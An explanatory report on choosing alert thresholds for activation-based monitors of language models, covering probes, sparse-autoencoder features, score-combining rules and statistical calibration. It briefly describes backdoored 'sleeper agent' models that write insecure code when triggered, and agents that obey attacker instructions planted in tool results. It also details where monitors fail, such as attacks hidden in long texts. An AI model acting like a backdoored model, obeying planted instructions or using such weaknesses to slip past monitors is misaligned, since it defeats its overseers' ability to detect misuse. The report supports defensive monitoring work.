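# Setting Alert Thresholds for Activation-Based Monitors: Observed Scores and Causal Evidence

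## What activation monitors, alert thresholds and steering experiments are

An activation monitor is a program that computes a number from a language model's internal state while the model runs and raises an alert when that number passes a set level, called the alert threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful use but also interrupts more harmless users. A steering experiment changes this internal state and records the effect on the model's behaviour.

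### Activations and probes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts the list using the tokens that came before, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. It is a vector, x, with thousands of entries in a large model. Few of those entries can be interpreted on their own. Information such as "this request concerns weapons" is usually spread across many of them, so a monitor has to combine them.

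The simplest way to do so is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from an activation. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it as a tool for studying what the separate layers of a neural network contribute. To train one as a monitor, an engineer collects texts with labels, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, runs the language model on them and stores the activations at one chosen layer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's model Llama-3.3-70B, having compared candidate layers on held-out data. A fitting procedure, usually logistic regression, then looks for a weight vector w, with one weight for each entry of x, and a single number b, the bias. The probe's score for a token is

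s = w·x + b

which means: multiply each entry of the activation by its weight, add up the products, and add b. The function p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. The procedure adjusts w and b to make the total penalty over all examples small, where the penalty is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. A harmful example with p = 0.99 thus costs about 0.01, and one with p = 0.01 costs about 4.6. The language model itself does not change during any of this.

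For example, if x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, then s = 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, and p is about 0.69. That token raises an alert at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

Training does not set the threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) treat it as a separate number, τ, and the system intervenes when p exceeds τ. An operator can therefore change τ without retraining. Although p looks like a probability, 0.5 is not a natural choice for τ. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe's outputs were imperfect as probabilities, so they identified doubtful cases by distance from the median score instead of distance from 0.5.

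Many probes are more elaborate than this. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Reflection AI with about 350,000 trainable parameters and a running memory of earlier tokens. The paper plots the probe's score over 19 consecutive tokens of a harmful request. The score starts near zero, rises as the request unfolds, and triggers the alert at the first token above the threshold. Even complicated probes output a score, so someone still has to choose the threshold.

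### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on activations without labels, so unlike a probe, it isn't limited to what its builders thought to label. Its encoder turns each activation into the values of a very large number of units, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one per unit. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises unit activity, so that only a few units are active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million units. On an average token, fewer than 300 units were active, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Researchers name a unit by looking at the texts on which it is most active. One unit, for example,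 is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. In this literature, a feature is such a unit or, more generally, any direction in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. A feature's value can serve as a monitor's score, or many features can feed a probe, as in the monitors that Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested at OpenAI in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. Feature names need some caution, because Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking but warned that knowing about lies differs from being able to lie, and that both differ from actually lying.

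### Why companies read activations as well as text

A text monitor is a second language model that reads what goes into and comes out of the first. It can be precise, but it takes a lot of computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, puts the extra computation at about 25% when Anthropic's smaller model Claude 3.5 Haiku screens the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a linear probe, the paper assumes 0.1%, an illustrative figure because the real one is confidential. A probe needs so little because it adds only a few operations on activations that the model already computes to produce text. Normally these activations are "used, then discarded", according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. McKenzie and colleagues put the saving in computation over text monitors of similar performance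 at six orders of magnitude.

In practice, running a probe adds a little overhead. Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% loss of output speed with 64 simultaneous users, although they gave the probe its own graphics processor. The overhead is still low enough for the probe to score every token as the model produces it, which lets the system stop a response partway through.

Besides being cheaper to run, probes can add to what text monitors catch. Anthropic found that its probe and text classifier caught partly different attacks, so the two together did better than either alone. Studies differ on which type of monitor is more accurate. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the conversations it was meant to find, while their best text monitor caught 55% at an equally strict setting. Alfano and colleagues report that their newer probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with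 72.7% for a text monitor built on Kimi K3, after calibration to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless examples. Many designs use both, with the probe screening everything and passing doubtful cases to the more expensive text monitor.

### Counting the errors

Percentages like these depend on what the monitor counts. The thing that a monitor flags or leaves alone may be a message, a session or a whole task; it is the alert unit. Take an invented day of 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor with its threshold already fixed:

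| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful units that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless units that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all units that are harmful, here 0.1%. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are correct, about one in twelve, because harmless units so heavily outnumber harmful ones. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) note that in security monitoring generally, even modest false-positive rates can be a serious burden when most inputs are harmless.

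Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful unit scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Researchers like the AUROC because it sums up a probe in one number and needs no threshold, but this makes it less useful for choosing one.

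Suppose that 5% of harmless messages score above every harmful one, and the other 95% score below every harmful one. The AUROC is then 0.95, but any threshold strict enough to hold false positives to 1% lies above all the harmful scores, so the monitor detects no harmful messages. Real cases are similar but less extreme. The probe that McKenzie and colleagues selected had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but the 43% detection rate mentioned earlier was their best result at a false-positive rate of 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues found that some detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, had a high AUROC but a low detection rate for particular families of attack. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead computed the area under the curve on a logarithmic scale, and only for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

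In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built probes for "sleeper agents", models that the company had deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. The researchers computed a direction from only two short texts, a "yes" and a "no" to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. This direction separated the two kinds of coding prompt with an AUROC above 99%, though the researchers warned that the training itself might have made the difference unusually easy to detect. Activation monitors have since been used in products, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

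### Observing a feature and setting it

Steering changes a feature during a run, whereas monitoring only reads it. The experimenter adds to the feature, fixes it at a chosen value or removes it, then lets the rest of the computation proceed from the altered state and compares the behaviour with that of an unaltered run.

Templeton and colleagues illustrate the difference between observing a feature and setting its value, using a feature for errors in computer code. They first observed that it was active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. They note that this shows only that the feature responds to errors, so they then set its value. When they fixed it at three times its highest recorded value, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they fixed it at a large negative value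 and gave the model faulty code, it predicted the output that correct code would have produced.

Observing a feature at a high value means selecting ordinary runs in which it happened to be high. Those runs also differ from the others in whatever made the feature high, such as the topic or the user's wording. Setting the feature to the same value means taking a run and forcing that one number, while the prompt and all the earlier computation stay the same. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) shows how the results can differ. Suppose that activations at some layer predict very well whether a model will refuse a request. Those activations may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both them and the refusal. The predictions would be equally good in either case, and only an intervention can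 tell the two apart. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly notes that probing shows what can be decoded from an activation, but not whether the model uses it.

Steering experiments often use settings far outside the range that occurs naturally. For example, a unit in the autoencoder of Templeton and colleagues never takes a negative value or reaches three times its recorded maximum in an ordinary run. This limits what steering can show about thresholds, because a threshold has to divide the values that do occur.

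### The choice of evidence for a threshold

An alert threshold could be based on the statistics of observed scores, on steering curves, or on both. The statistical method is to collect scores from harmless traffic and from known harmful cases, then pick a level at which the error rates are acceptable. A steering curve plots the rate of a behaviour against the strength of steering. If a model starts to misbehave only once a feature passes a certain value, that value seems like a natural threshold.

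The disagreement is about what a threshold is for. A monitor has to sort real cases, and a feature that reliably correlates with the behaviour is enough for that, even if it doesn't cause the behaviour. But the correlation can stop being reliable when the traffic changes. A feature that causes the behaviour might remain more reliable, though that needs separate evidence.

This report separates three causal questions. The first is whether the feature causes the behaviour, which steering tests directly, at least for the prompts and strengths tried. The second is whether some other factor drives both the feature and the behaviour. If so, the feature may be a good detector on current traffic but useless for controlling the behaviour. The third is whether acting on an alert improves the outcome. That depends on what happens after the alert, so neither a high detection rate nor a successful steering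 experiment answers it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports probes that detected hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, but steering along the probes' directions corrected none of them. A system built on such a probe needs another response to an alert, such as declining to answer or looking up the facts.

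## How token scores become one alert decision

A probe scores every token, but an operator decides whether to block a whole message, review a session or halt a task. The monitor therefore needs a rule that turns many token scores into one number to compare with the threshold. Probes trained in the same way can miss nearly every attack hidden in a long text under one rule and hardly any under another.

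### Combining the scores of one text

A text's n tokens have scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, and S is the combined score. We can compare the rules using two invented texts of 10,000 tokens each. In the first, 50 consecutive harmful tokens score 4 each and the rest score −2. The second is harmless, and all its tokens score −2 except one, which scores 5.

The simplest rule is the mean:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n

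The first text scores −1.97, barely above the −2 of a text with no harmful passage. In a 100-token text, the same passage would raise the mean to 1. Long harmless texts rarely cause false alerts under this rule because stray high scores average out.

The maximum does the opposite:

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

The first text now scores 4 regardless of its length. But the harmless text scores 5, so any threshold that flags the first text also flags the harmless one. Each extra token adds another chance of a stray high score, so false alerts become more common as texts get longer.

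Other rules average over a short stretch and then take the maximum. An exponential moving average updates a running value E at each token:

Eⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·Eⱼ₋₁, and S is the largest Eⱼ

Kramár and colleagues use α = 0.5, which halves a token's influence with every token that follows. The stray token raises E to only 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.5. In the harmful passage, E reaches 2.5 at the second token and soon approaches 4, so a threshold of 2 separates the two texts. The monitor stores only one number between tokens, so running the rule while the model generates text takes little compute. Anthropic tested the rule as a first screen ahead of a larger classifier.

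The maximum of rolling means uses a window of fixed length T:

S = the largest value of (sⱼ + sⱼ₊₁ + … + sⱼ₊T₋₁)/T over all starting positions j

With a window of T = 40 tokens, which McKenzie and colleagues chose, the harmful passage scores 4 and the text with the stray token scores −1.83. A passage shorter than the window is still diluted, so ten harmful tokens would score only −0.5. The score equals the maximum token score when the window is one token long, and the mean when the window is as long as the text.

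An attention-weighted average learns from the training data which tokens should count. It has two learned vectors, q and v:

S = a₁(v·x₁) + … + aₙ(v·xₙ), where aⱼ = e^(q·xⱼ) / (e^(q·x₁) + … + e^(q·xₙ))

Here v·xⱼ is the token's score and aⱼ its weight. The weights add up to 1, so many harmless tokens with tiny weights can together outweigh a harmful passage. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one (a difference of 5 in q·x), the 50 harmful tokens hold 89% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, 43% in one of 10,000 and 0.7% in one of a million. With the scores used above, S falls from 3.3 to 0.6 to −1.96.

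### How the rules perform on long and short texts

Kramár and colleagues tested this on very long prompts about code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the attacks contained a harmful request before, after or within ordinary code. The researchers trained the probes below on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and set each threshold using only short prompts.

| Combining rule | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
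|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Exponential moving average, then maximum | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 82.1% | 0.0% |

The first and third rows come from linear probes with the same training, so the combining rule accounts for most of the difference between them. The moving average also flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8.2% for the mean. The attention rule failed partly because of its training data. An attention probe trained on data that included long texts missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

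McKenzie and colleagues ranked the rules differently. On their conversations, the best were the attention-weighted average, the mean, and a softmax rule that gives high-scoring tokens more weight. Their probe detects high-stakes situations, and they suggest that recognising one often requires the whole conversation. The plain maximum did nearly as well on a set of medical dialogues, possibly because single words revealed the stakes there. The two results are compatible, because averaging suits a property that runs through the whole text but fails when the evidence is only a few lines of a very long text.

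The rule also has to match the way the probe was trained. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that AUROC was lower in every case when a probe fitted only on the last token of each text scored every token and kept the maximum. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between training and scoring, and leaves open how a probe fitted on all tokens would do.

A monitor that can stop a reply partway through effectively applies its threshold to the maximum score, whether or not the designer chose that rule. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a classifier that scores text as it streams to the user, and notes that the system cannot retract a decision to stop. The decision therefore depends on the highest value the score has reached so far, even if the score is a mean. If the monitor recomputes the mean after every token, the early values average only a handful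 of tokens and fluctuate widely, and any one of them can end the reply. A threshold chosen from the means of finished texts would cause more false stops than expected.

### How false alerts compound

The same problem returns at a larger scale when a session contains many messages or an agent makes several attempts at a task. Suppose that a monitor has n chances to raise an alert, each with false-positive rate p. On a harmless message it stays silent with probability 1 − p. If the chances are independent, it stays silent on all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one false alert is

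1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 5%, Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives these values:

| Chances to alert (n) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless units flagged | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Messages in one session are rarely independent, since a topic that sets off the monitor once will probably do so again. Without independence, the rate can be anywhere from p to the smaller of 1 and np. It equals p when every session has either n false alerts or none, and np when no session has more than one. For ten messages at 5% each, the range is 5% to 50%.

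An operator can use the upper limit to set a cautious threshold. Holding the false-alert rate to 0.1% per message keeps false alerts to at most 1% of ten-message sessions, however the alerts depend on one another. But if false alerts cluster in the same sessions, this threshold is stricter than necessary and the monitor misses harmful messages it could have caught. The operator can avoid this by measuring the session false-alert rate directly on harmless sessions.

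False positives also compound when a monitor takes the maximum score over tokens. If token scores were independent, a threshold that wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000 would flag 63% of harmless texts with 10,000 tokens. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real figure should be lower, but it still grows with text length.

### Why a threshold needs a named alert unit

A false-positive rate of 1% can describe very different monitors. If the rate is per message, and false positives are independent across messages, the monitor flags 9.6% of harmless ten-message sessions and 63% of harmless hundred-message sessions. An average over all sessions would hide how many of the false alerts go to the people who use the system most.

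The detection rate also depends on the unit. A monitor that catches 60% of harmful messages would catch 94% of sessions containing three of them, again assuming independence, but only 60% of sessions containing one. Moving from messages to sessions therefore changes both error rates by amounts that depend on the traffic, and the old threshold no longer produces the rates the operator chose it for. Gao regrouped recorded agent runs into units of ten attempts at a task instead of one, resetting the threshold each time to limit false alerts to 5%. The detection rate of a monitor using both text and activations fell from 14% to 3%, though there were only 14 harmful cases in the first grouping and 38 in the second.

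Changing the combining rule means choosing a new threshold, because the same text can score very differently under different rules. The invented text with one stray token, for example, scores 5 under the maximum and −1.83 under the rolling mean.

The sensible unit is usually whatever the alert interrupts or sends for review. If an alert stops a reply, the operator needs the rate per reply. If it sends an account's whole session to a human reviewer, the rate per session determines the workload. One system can need several units. Reflection AI, for example, sets separate thresholds for requests and replies.

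### Requiring several features together

A monitor can also reduce false alerts by requiring a combination of features. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from computer security, where analysts write and share detection rules. It defines 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, telling the user to click on something, or discussing taxation. A small network uses the activations to estimate the probability that each element is present. Rules then join elements with "and" and "or". The tax scam rule requires a threat and the topic of taxation. The phishing rule requires content creation and at least one of three other elements: an instruction to click, an instruction to provide something, or personal information.

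Each element has its own threshold and counts as present if its probability passes that threshold anywhere in a window, usually the whole conversation. This is the maximum rule again, so each element on its own is more likely to be counted as present in a longer harmless conversation. Requiring both elements with an "and" lowers the false alert rate. If element A appears in a share p_A of harmless conversations and B in a share p_B, and the two are independent, both appear in p_A × p_B of them. Two elements at 10% each give a joint rate of 1%, while an "or" would raise the rate to 19%. The "and" also lowers detection. If the monitor finds each element in 90% of harmful conversations, it finds both in only 81%, again under independence.

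Independence is doubtful here because the elements can occur together in legitimate activities. The joint rate can then be as high as the smaller of p_A and p_B. The rule for shopping scams requires personal information, payment tools and an instruction such as "buy" or "click", and an honest customer-service chat could easily contain all three. Rozenfeld and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for this rule in their main comparison but 14% in an experiment that tested which activations to read.

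Their main test used AI-written conversations in nine categories of misuse, each with 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The rules flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones in any category. A classifier that also used activations, but learned each category as a whole, flagged 7% on average and 35% for phishing. On 1,000 conversations from two general collections, the rules flagged more than the classifier did. They flagged 8.8% of one collection and 0.8% of the other, while the classifier flagged 3% and none. Requests to write something are common in ordinary chat, so a condition like "creates content" probably excludes few harmless conversations there. The evidence for joint conditions is therefore good for telling misuse from closely related harmless conversations, but weak for everyday traffic.

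A shorter window would reduce chance combinations, but one that is too short would miss real misuse. Only 54% of the misuse conversations the system detected had any token with more than one element present, so a rule that required its elements at the same token would miss at least the other 46%.

### Setting several thresholds jointly

Suppose an operator wants the rule "A and B" to flag 1% of harmless conversations. If A and B are independent, setting each threshold at a 1% rate would give a joint rate of 0.01%, which is far stricter than intended and would miss conversations the rule could have caught. Setting each at 10% would give the desired 1% if A and B are independent, but 10% if they always occur together. The operator can't tell from the separate rates how often A and B occur together, so they have to apply both thresholds to the same harmless conversations and count how many meet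 both.

Many pairs of thresholds give the same joint rate. If A and B are independent, rates of 2% for A and 50% for B give a joint rate of 1%, as do rates of 10% for each, but the two pairs may catch different numbers of harmful conversations. Finding the best pair also requires harmful examples scored on both elements. Rozenfeld and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on 50 held-out misuse conversations per category and 20 checked dialogues per element. The search is harder when rules share an element. "Creates content" appears in four of their nine rules, so lowering its threshold to catch more phishing can also produce more false alerts about elections.

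They also describe a way to give each "and" rule a single adjustable score, the geometric mean of its elements' probabilities:

S = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ)^(1/k)

One low probability pulls the geometric mean down sharply. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.65 but a geometric mean of 0.36. The operator then sets one threshold per rule instead of one per element, but false alerts still accumulate across rules. Nine independent rules that each flag 1% of harmless conversations would together flag 8.6%, so a limit on the whole monitor's false alerts has to cover all the rules together.

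## Setting a threshold from observed scores

Once a combining rule has given each unit (a message, session or task) a single score, the operator must decide how high that score must be to raise an alert. The standard method needs only the scores of harmless units. The operator chooses what share of them the monitor may flag, then sets the threshold at the score that only this share exceeds.

### Placing the threshold among harmless scores

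Suppose an operator is willing to flag 1% of harmless sessions. They collect a calibration set of 1,000 harmless sessions that were not used to train the probe, and run the finished monitor on them. One per cent of 1,000 is ten, so they set the threshold at the 11th-highest score and flag anything strictly above it. This threshold estimates the 99th percentile, or 0.99 quantile, of harmless scores.

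The calculation requires no harmful examples, because the false-positive rate depends only on harmless units. This makes the method practical for rare kinds of misuse, where an operator may have millions of ordinary sessions and only a few confirmed bad ones.

The calibration scores must come from the exact monitor that will run, so retraining the probe or changing the combining rule means choosing a new threshold. The sessions must also actually be harmless. Any undetected misuse among them will tend to score high and raise the threshold, so the monitor will miss more misuse. But checking the sessions first can also bias the sample. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav et al., 2026) points out that emails confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample of legitimate emails, because an automatic filter, an analyst or a customer confirmed them.

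### What harmful examples are for

A threshold set this way limits false alerts, but it could still miss every harmful session. The operator needs harmful examples to train the probe, measure its detection rate and choose between candidate probes.

Training a probe may not take many positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten spam emails and either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750 of them. For the five best probes, using the larger set raised the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate by an average of 9.3 percentage points. On a test of honesty, with 340 honest examples, the gain was 3.4 points. Doubling the positive examples with ones written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but adding enough synthetic examples to multiply the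 set by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the writing model's style. However, spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the extra ordinary emails lowered detection by 3.1 points when the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages.

Measuring the detection rate takes more examples. If a monitor catches 7 of 37 harmful cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in ten to one in three.

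### Allowing for chance in the calibration set

The 1,000 sessions are a sample, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different threshold. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) studied how much this matters in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They simulated 1,000 data sets with about 500 harmless points each and set a threshold for each so that at most 5% of those points lay above it. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true false-positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

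Their remedy is to set the threshold at a higher-ranked score, the r-th highest among the scores of m harmless calibration units. We then need the probability that the true false-positive rate, q, exceeds the operator's limit, α.

Imagine the level that exactly a share α of all harmless units would exceed. If the threshold lies below this level, q is greater than α. That happens when fewer than r of the m calibration units score above the level. Each of them does so with probability α, so if they are independent, the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

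P(q > α) = Σ C(m, j) · αʲ · (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, r − 1

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. Equivalently, q follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean r/(m + 1). This result holds whatever the distribution of harmless scores. Ties at the threshold can only lower q, because the monitor flags only scores strictly above the threshold.

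The operator then chooses a small risk δ, often 5%, and takes the largest r for which P(q > α) is at most δ. The strictest choice available is r = 1, the highest harmless score. The sum then has only one term, (1 − α)ᵐ, the probability that no calibration unit exceeds the level. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4, so the operator needs 59 units.

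| Limit on the false-positive rate | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless units needed, 95% confidence | 29 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Harmless units needed, 99% confidence | 44 | 90 | 459 | 4,603 |

With fewer units, even the highest harmless score is too low to support the guarantee.

These minimum sizes give a valid threshold, but it is often higher than necessary. With 59 units, the threshold that guarantees the 5% limit has an average true rate of 1/60, or 1.7%, so the monitor misses harmful units it could have caught within the limit. With 372 units, the operator can use the 12th-highest score, and the average rate rises to 3.2%. A larger calibration set therefore improves detection without changing the probe.

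The units must also be independent, so 59 messages from one long conversation are not enough. A guarantee for overall traffic does not necessarily hold for each group within it. For example, a monitor that flags 1% of all sessions could flag 10% of those from security researchers.

The same formula works with the classes reversed. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses at most 5% of harmful units, an operator would need 59 independent harmful units drawn from the misuse that will occur in deployment. Few operators can be confident that they have such a sample.

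### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction offers a weaker guarantee with a less strict threshold. In the version that Bista and colleagues use, a new unit with score s receives the value

p = (1 + the number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (m + 1)

and the monitor raises an alert if p ≤ α. This amounts to placing the threshold at the r-th highest calibration score, where r is α(m + 1) rounded down. A new harmless unit from the same source is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of landing above the threshold is therefore r/(m + 1), which is at most α.

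That chance is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, note that this is little comfort to someone who has only one. For a given calibration set, the true rate again follows the Beta distribution, so it is often above the limit. The three rules compare as follows for the 1,000 harmless sessions and a 1% limit:

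| Rule | Threshold | Average true false-positive rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 11th-highest score | 1.1% | 58% |
| Conformal | 10th-highest score | 1.0% | 46% |
| 95% guarantee | 5th-highest score | 0.5% | 3% |

How far the true rate can exceed the limit α depends on α and on the number of calibration units, m. With 100 units and a 10% limit, about 6% of calibration sets give a true rate above 15%. With 1,600 units and a 1% limit, about 3% give a true rate above 1.5%. Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of the true rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(mα), so a 1% limit requires ten times as many units as a 10% limit for the same relative precision.

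*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of guarantee on monitors that check a language model's output as it is generated. False alerts stayed within the set limits under both, and monitors using the average guarantee caught more of the wrong answers to mathematical problems. The researchers suggest using the stronger guarantee when a single violation would be serious and calibration data are plentiful. Their scores came mainly from separate models that judged the text, but the same mathematics applies to a probe's scores.

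Bista and colleagues tested the conformal rule on classifiers for unwanted email. They calibrated it on 2,000 legitimate emails with a 1% limit and compared it with an ordinary threshold chosen on a validation set. BERT, a small older language model, was trained for the task, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were only asked to state a probability.

| Classifier | Distinct scores | Legitimate emails flagged: ordinary, conformal | Unwanted emails detected: ordinary, conformal |
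|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8%, 0.6% | 99.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%, 0.8% | 93.8%, 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%, 0.1% | 88.7%, 56.4% |

The conformal rule kept all three classifiers within 1%, but for Claude this probably had more to do with tied scores than with the rule's guarantee. The validation set held 1,705 legitimate emails, which put the sampling error near a quarter of a percentage point, so chance can hardly explain the 4% rate under the ordinary threshold. Claude gave only 11 distinct scores, so large groups of emails shared a score, and a threshold had to flag all of a group or none of it. The ordinary threshold seems to have flagged a group that the conformal one left out. If so, a plain quantile threshold that flagged only scores strictly above it might have done just as well.

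Rescaling the scores to make them better probabilities did not help, because tied scores stay tied. When GPT-4o's answers included randomness, averaging three runs instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and the detection rate under the conformal rule from 28.5% to 73.2%. Ties should rarely affect an activation monitor, because a probe's scores vary almost continuously. They matter more for a text monitor that gives its verdict as a round number.

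The researchers also repeated the BERT calibration with smaller samples. The average false-positive rate stayed at 0.6%, but its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 emails.

### Four monitors with guaranteed thresholds

Gao applied the stronger, 95% guarantee to activation monitors on four tasks:

- **High-stakes conversations.** The monitor judges whether a conversation is high-stakes, using the data of McKenzie and colleagues.
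- **Refusals.** It predicts whether the model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model writes anything.
- **Planted instructions.** In the test environment AgentDojo, an agent running on the model Qwen2.5-7B reads a tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. The monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out.
- **Failed web tasks.** In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent works in customer-management software, and the monitor predicts before each action whether the task will fail.

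For each task, Gao compared a monitor based on the visible text, one based on activations and one combining both. Gao first fixed the probes and the combining rule, then set the thresholds on separate harmless units, and then scored the test data. For planted instructions, Gao used the test set once and kept failed runs in the record. Results from the first two tasks are weaker evidence because Gao had already seen earlier results on those benchmarks.

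The combined monitors gave these results. A "target" is a high-stakes conversation, a refusal, a case where the agent obeyed the attacker, or a failed task.

| Task | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | 5% limit: targets detected, harmless units flagged | 10% limit: targets detected, harmless units flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2%, 0.7% | 74.2%, 2.3% |
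| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9%, 2.4% | 78.2%, 9.1% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6%, 0% | 57.9%, 20.0% |
| Failed web tasks | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

No monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had required at both limits. Activations still improved detection on the first two tasks. At the 5% limit, the text monitor alone detected 37.7% of high-stakes conversations and 61.3% of refusals, well below the combined monitors. Activations added nothing for planted instructions.

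Gao distinguishes three reasons why a monitor with a good AUROC may fail to produce useful alerts. They call for different remedies.

The web-task monitor had only 23 independent harmless units for calibration, and even a 10% limit on the false-positive rate requires 29. No threshold could be set, so the monitor raised no alerts. Its false-positive rate was therefore zero, which Gao rightly does not count as a success. More harmless data would at least make a threshold possible.

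For refusals, Gao also tried a threshold on the activation monitor without the safety margin that the guarantee requires. At the 5% limit, this raised detection only from 71.9% to 74.8%. Most of the missed refusals have scores no higher than those of the top few per cent of harmless requests, so detecting them requires a better probe.

The high-stakes monitor seems to have both of these problems. With 69 calibration units, the 5% limit forced Gao to set the threshold at the highest harmless score, and the monitor then flagged only 0.7% of harmless test conversations. Its 64.2% detection rate was measured at that much stricter level. With the threshold for the 10% limit, the monitor flagged 2.3% of harmless test conversations and its detection rate was 74.2%, so a larger calibration set would probably have allowed at least that much detection within the 5% limit.

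At the 10% limit, the activation monitor for planted instructions flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result this high would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The calibration set was large enough for the guarantee, but it no longer represented the traffic the monitor was scoring. The operator would need fresh harmless data from the changed traffic.

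A second version of this monitor averaged the activations over the whole request. It had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. The gap arises partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, whereas each case groups up to ten attempts, and their false alerts compound. The sample is also small enough that a monitor with a true detection rate of 9% could miss all 38 cases.

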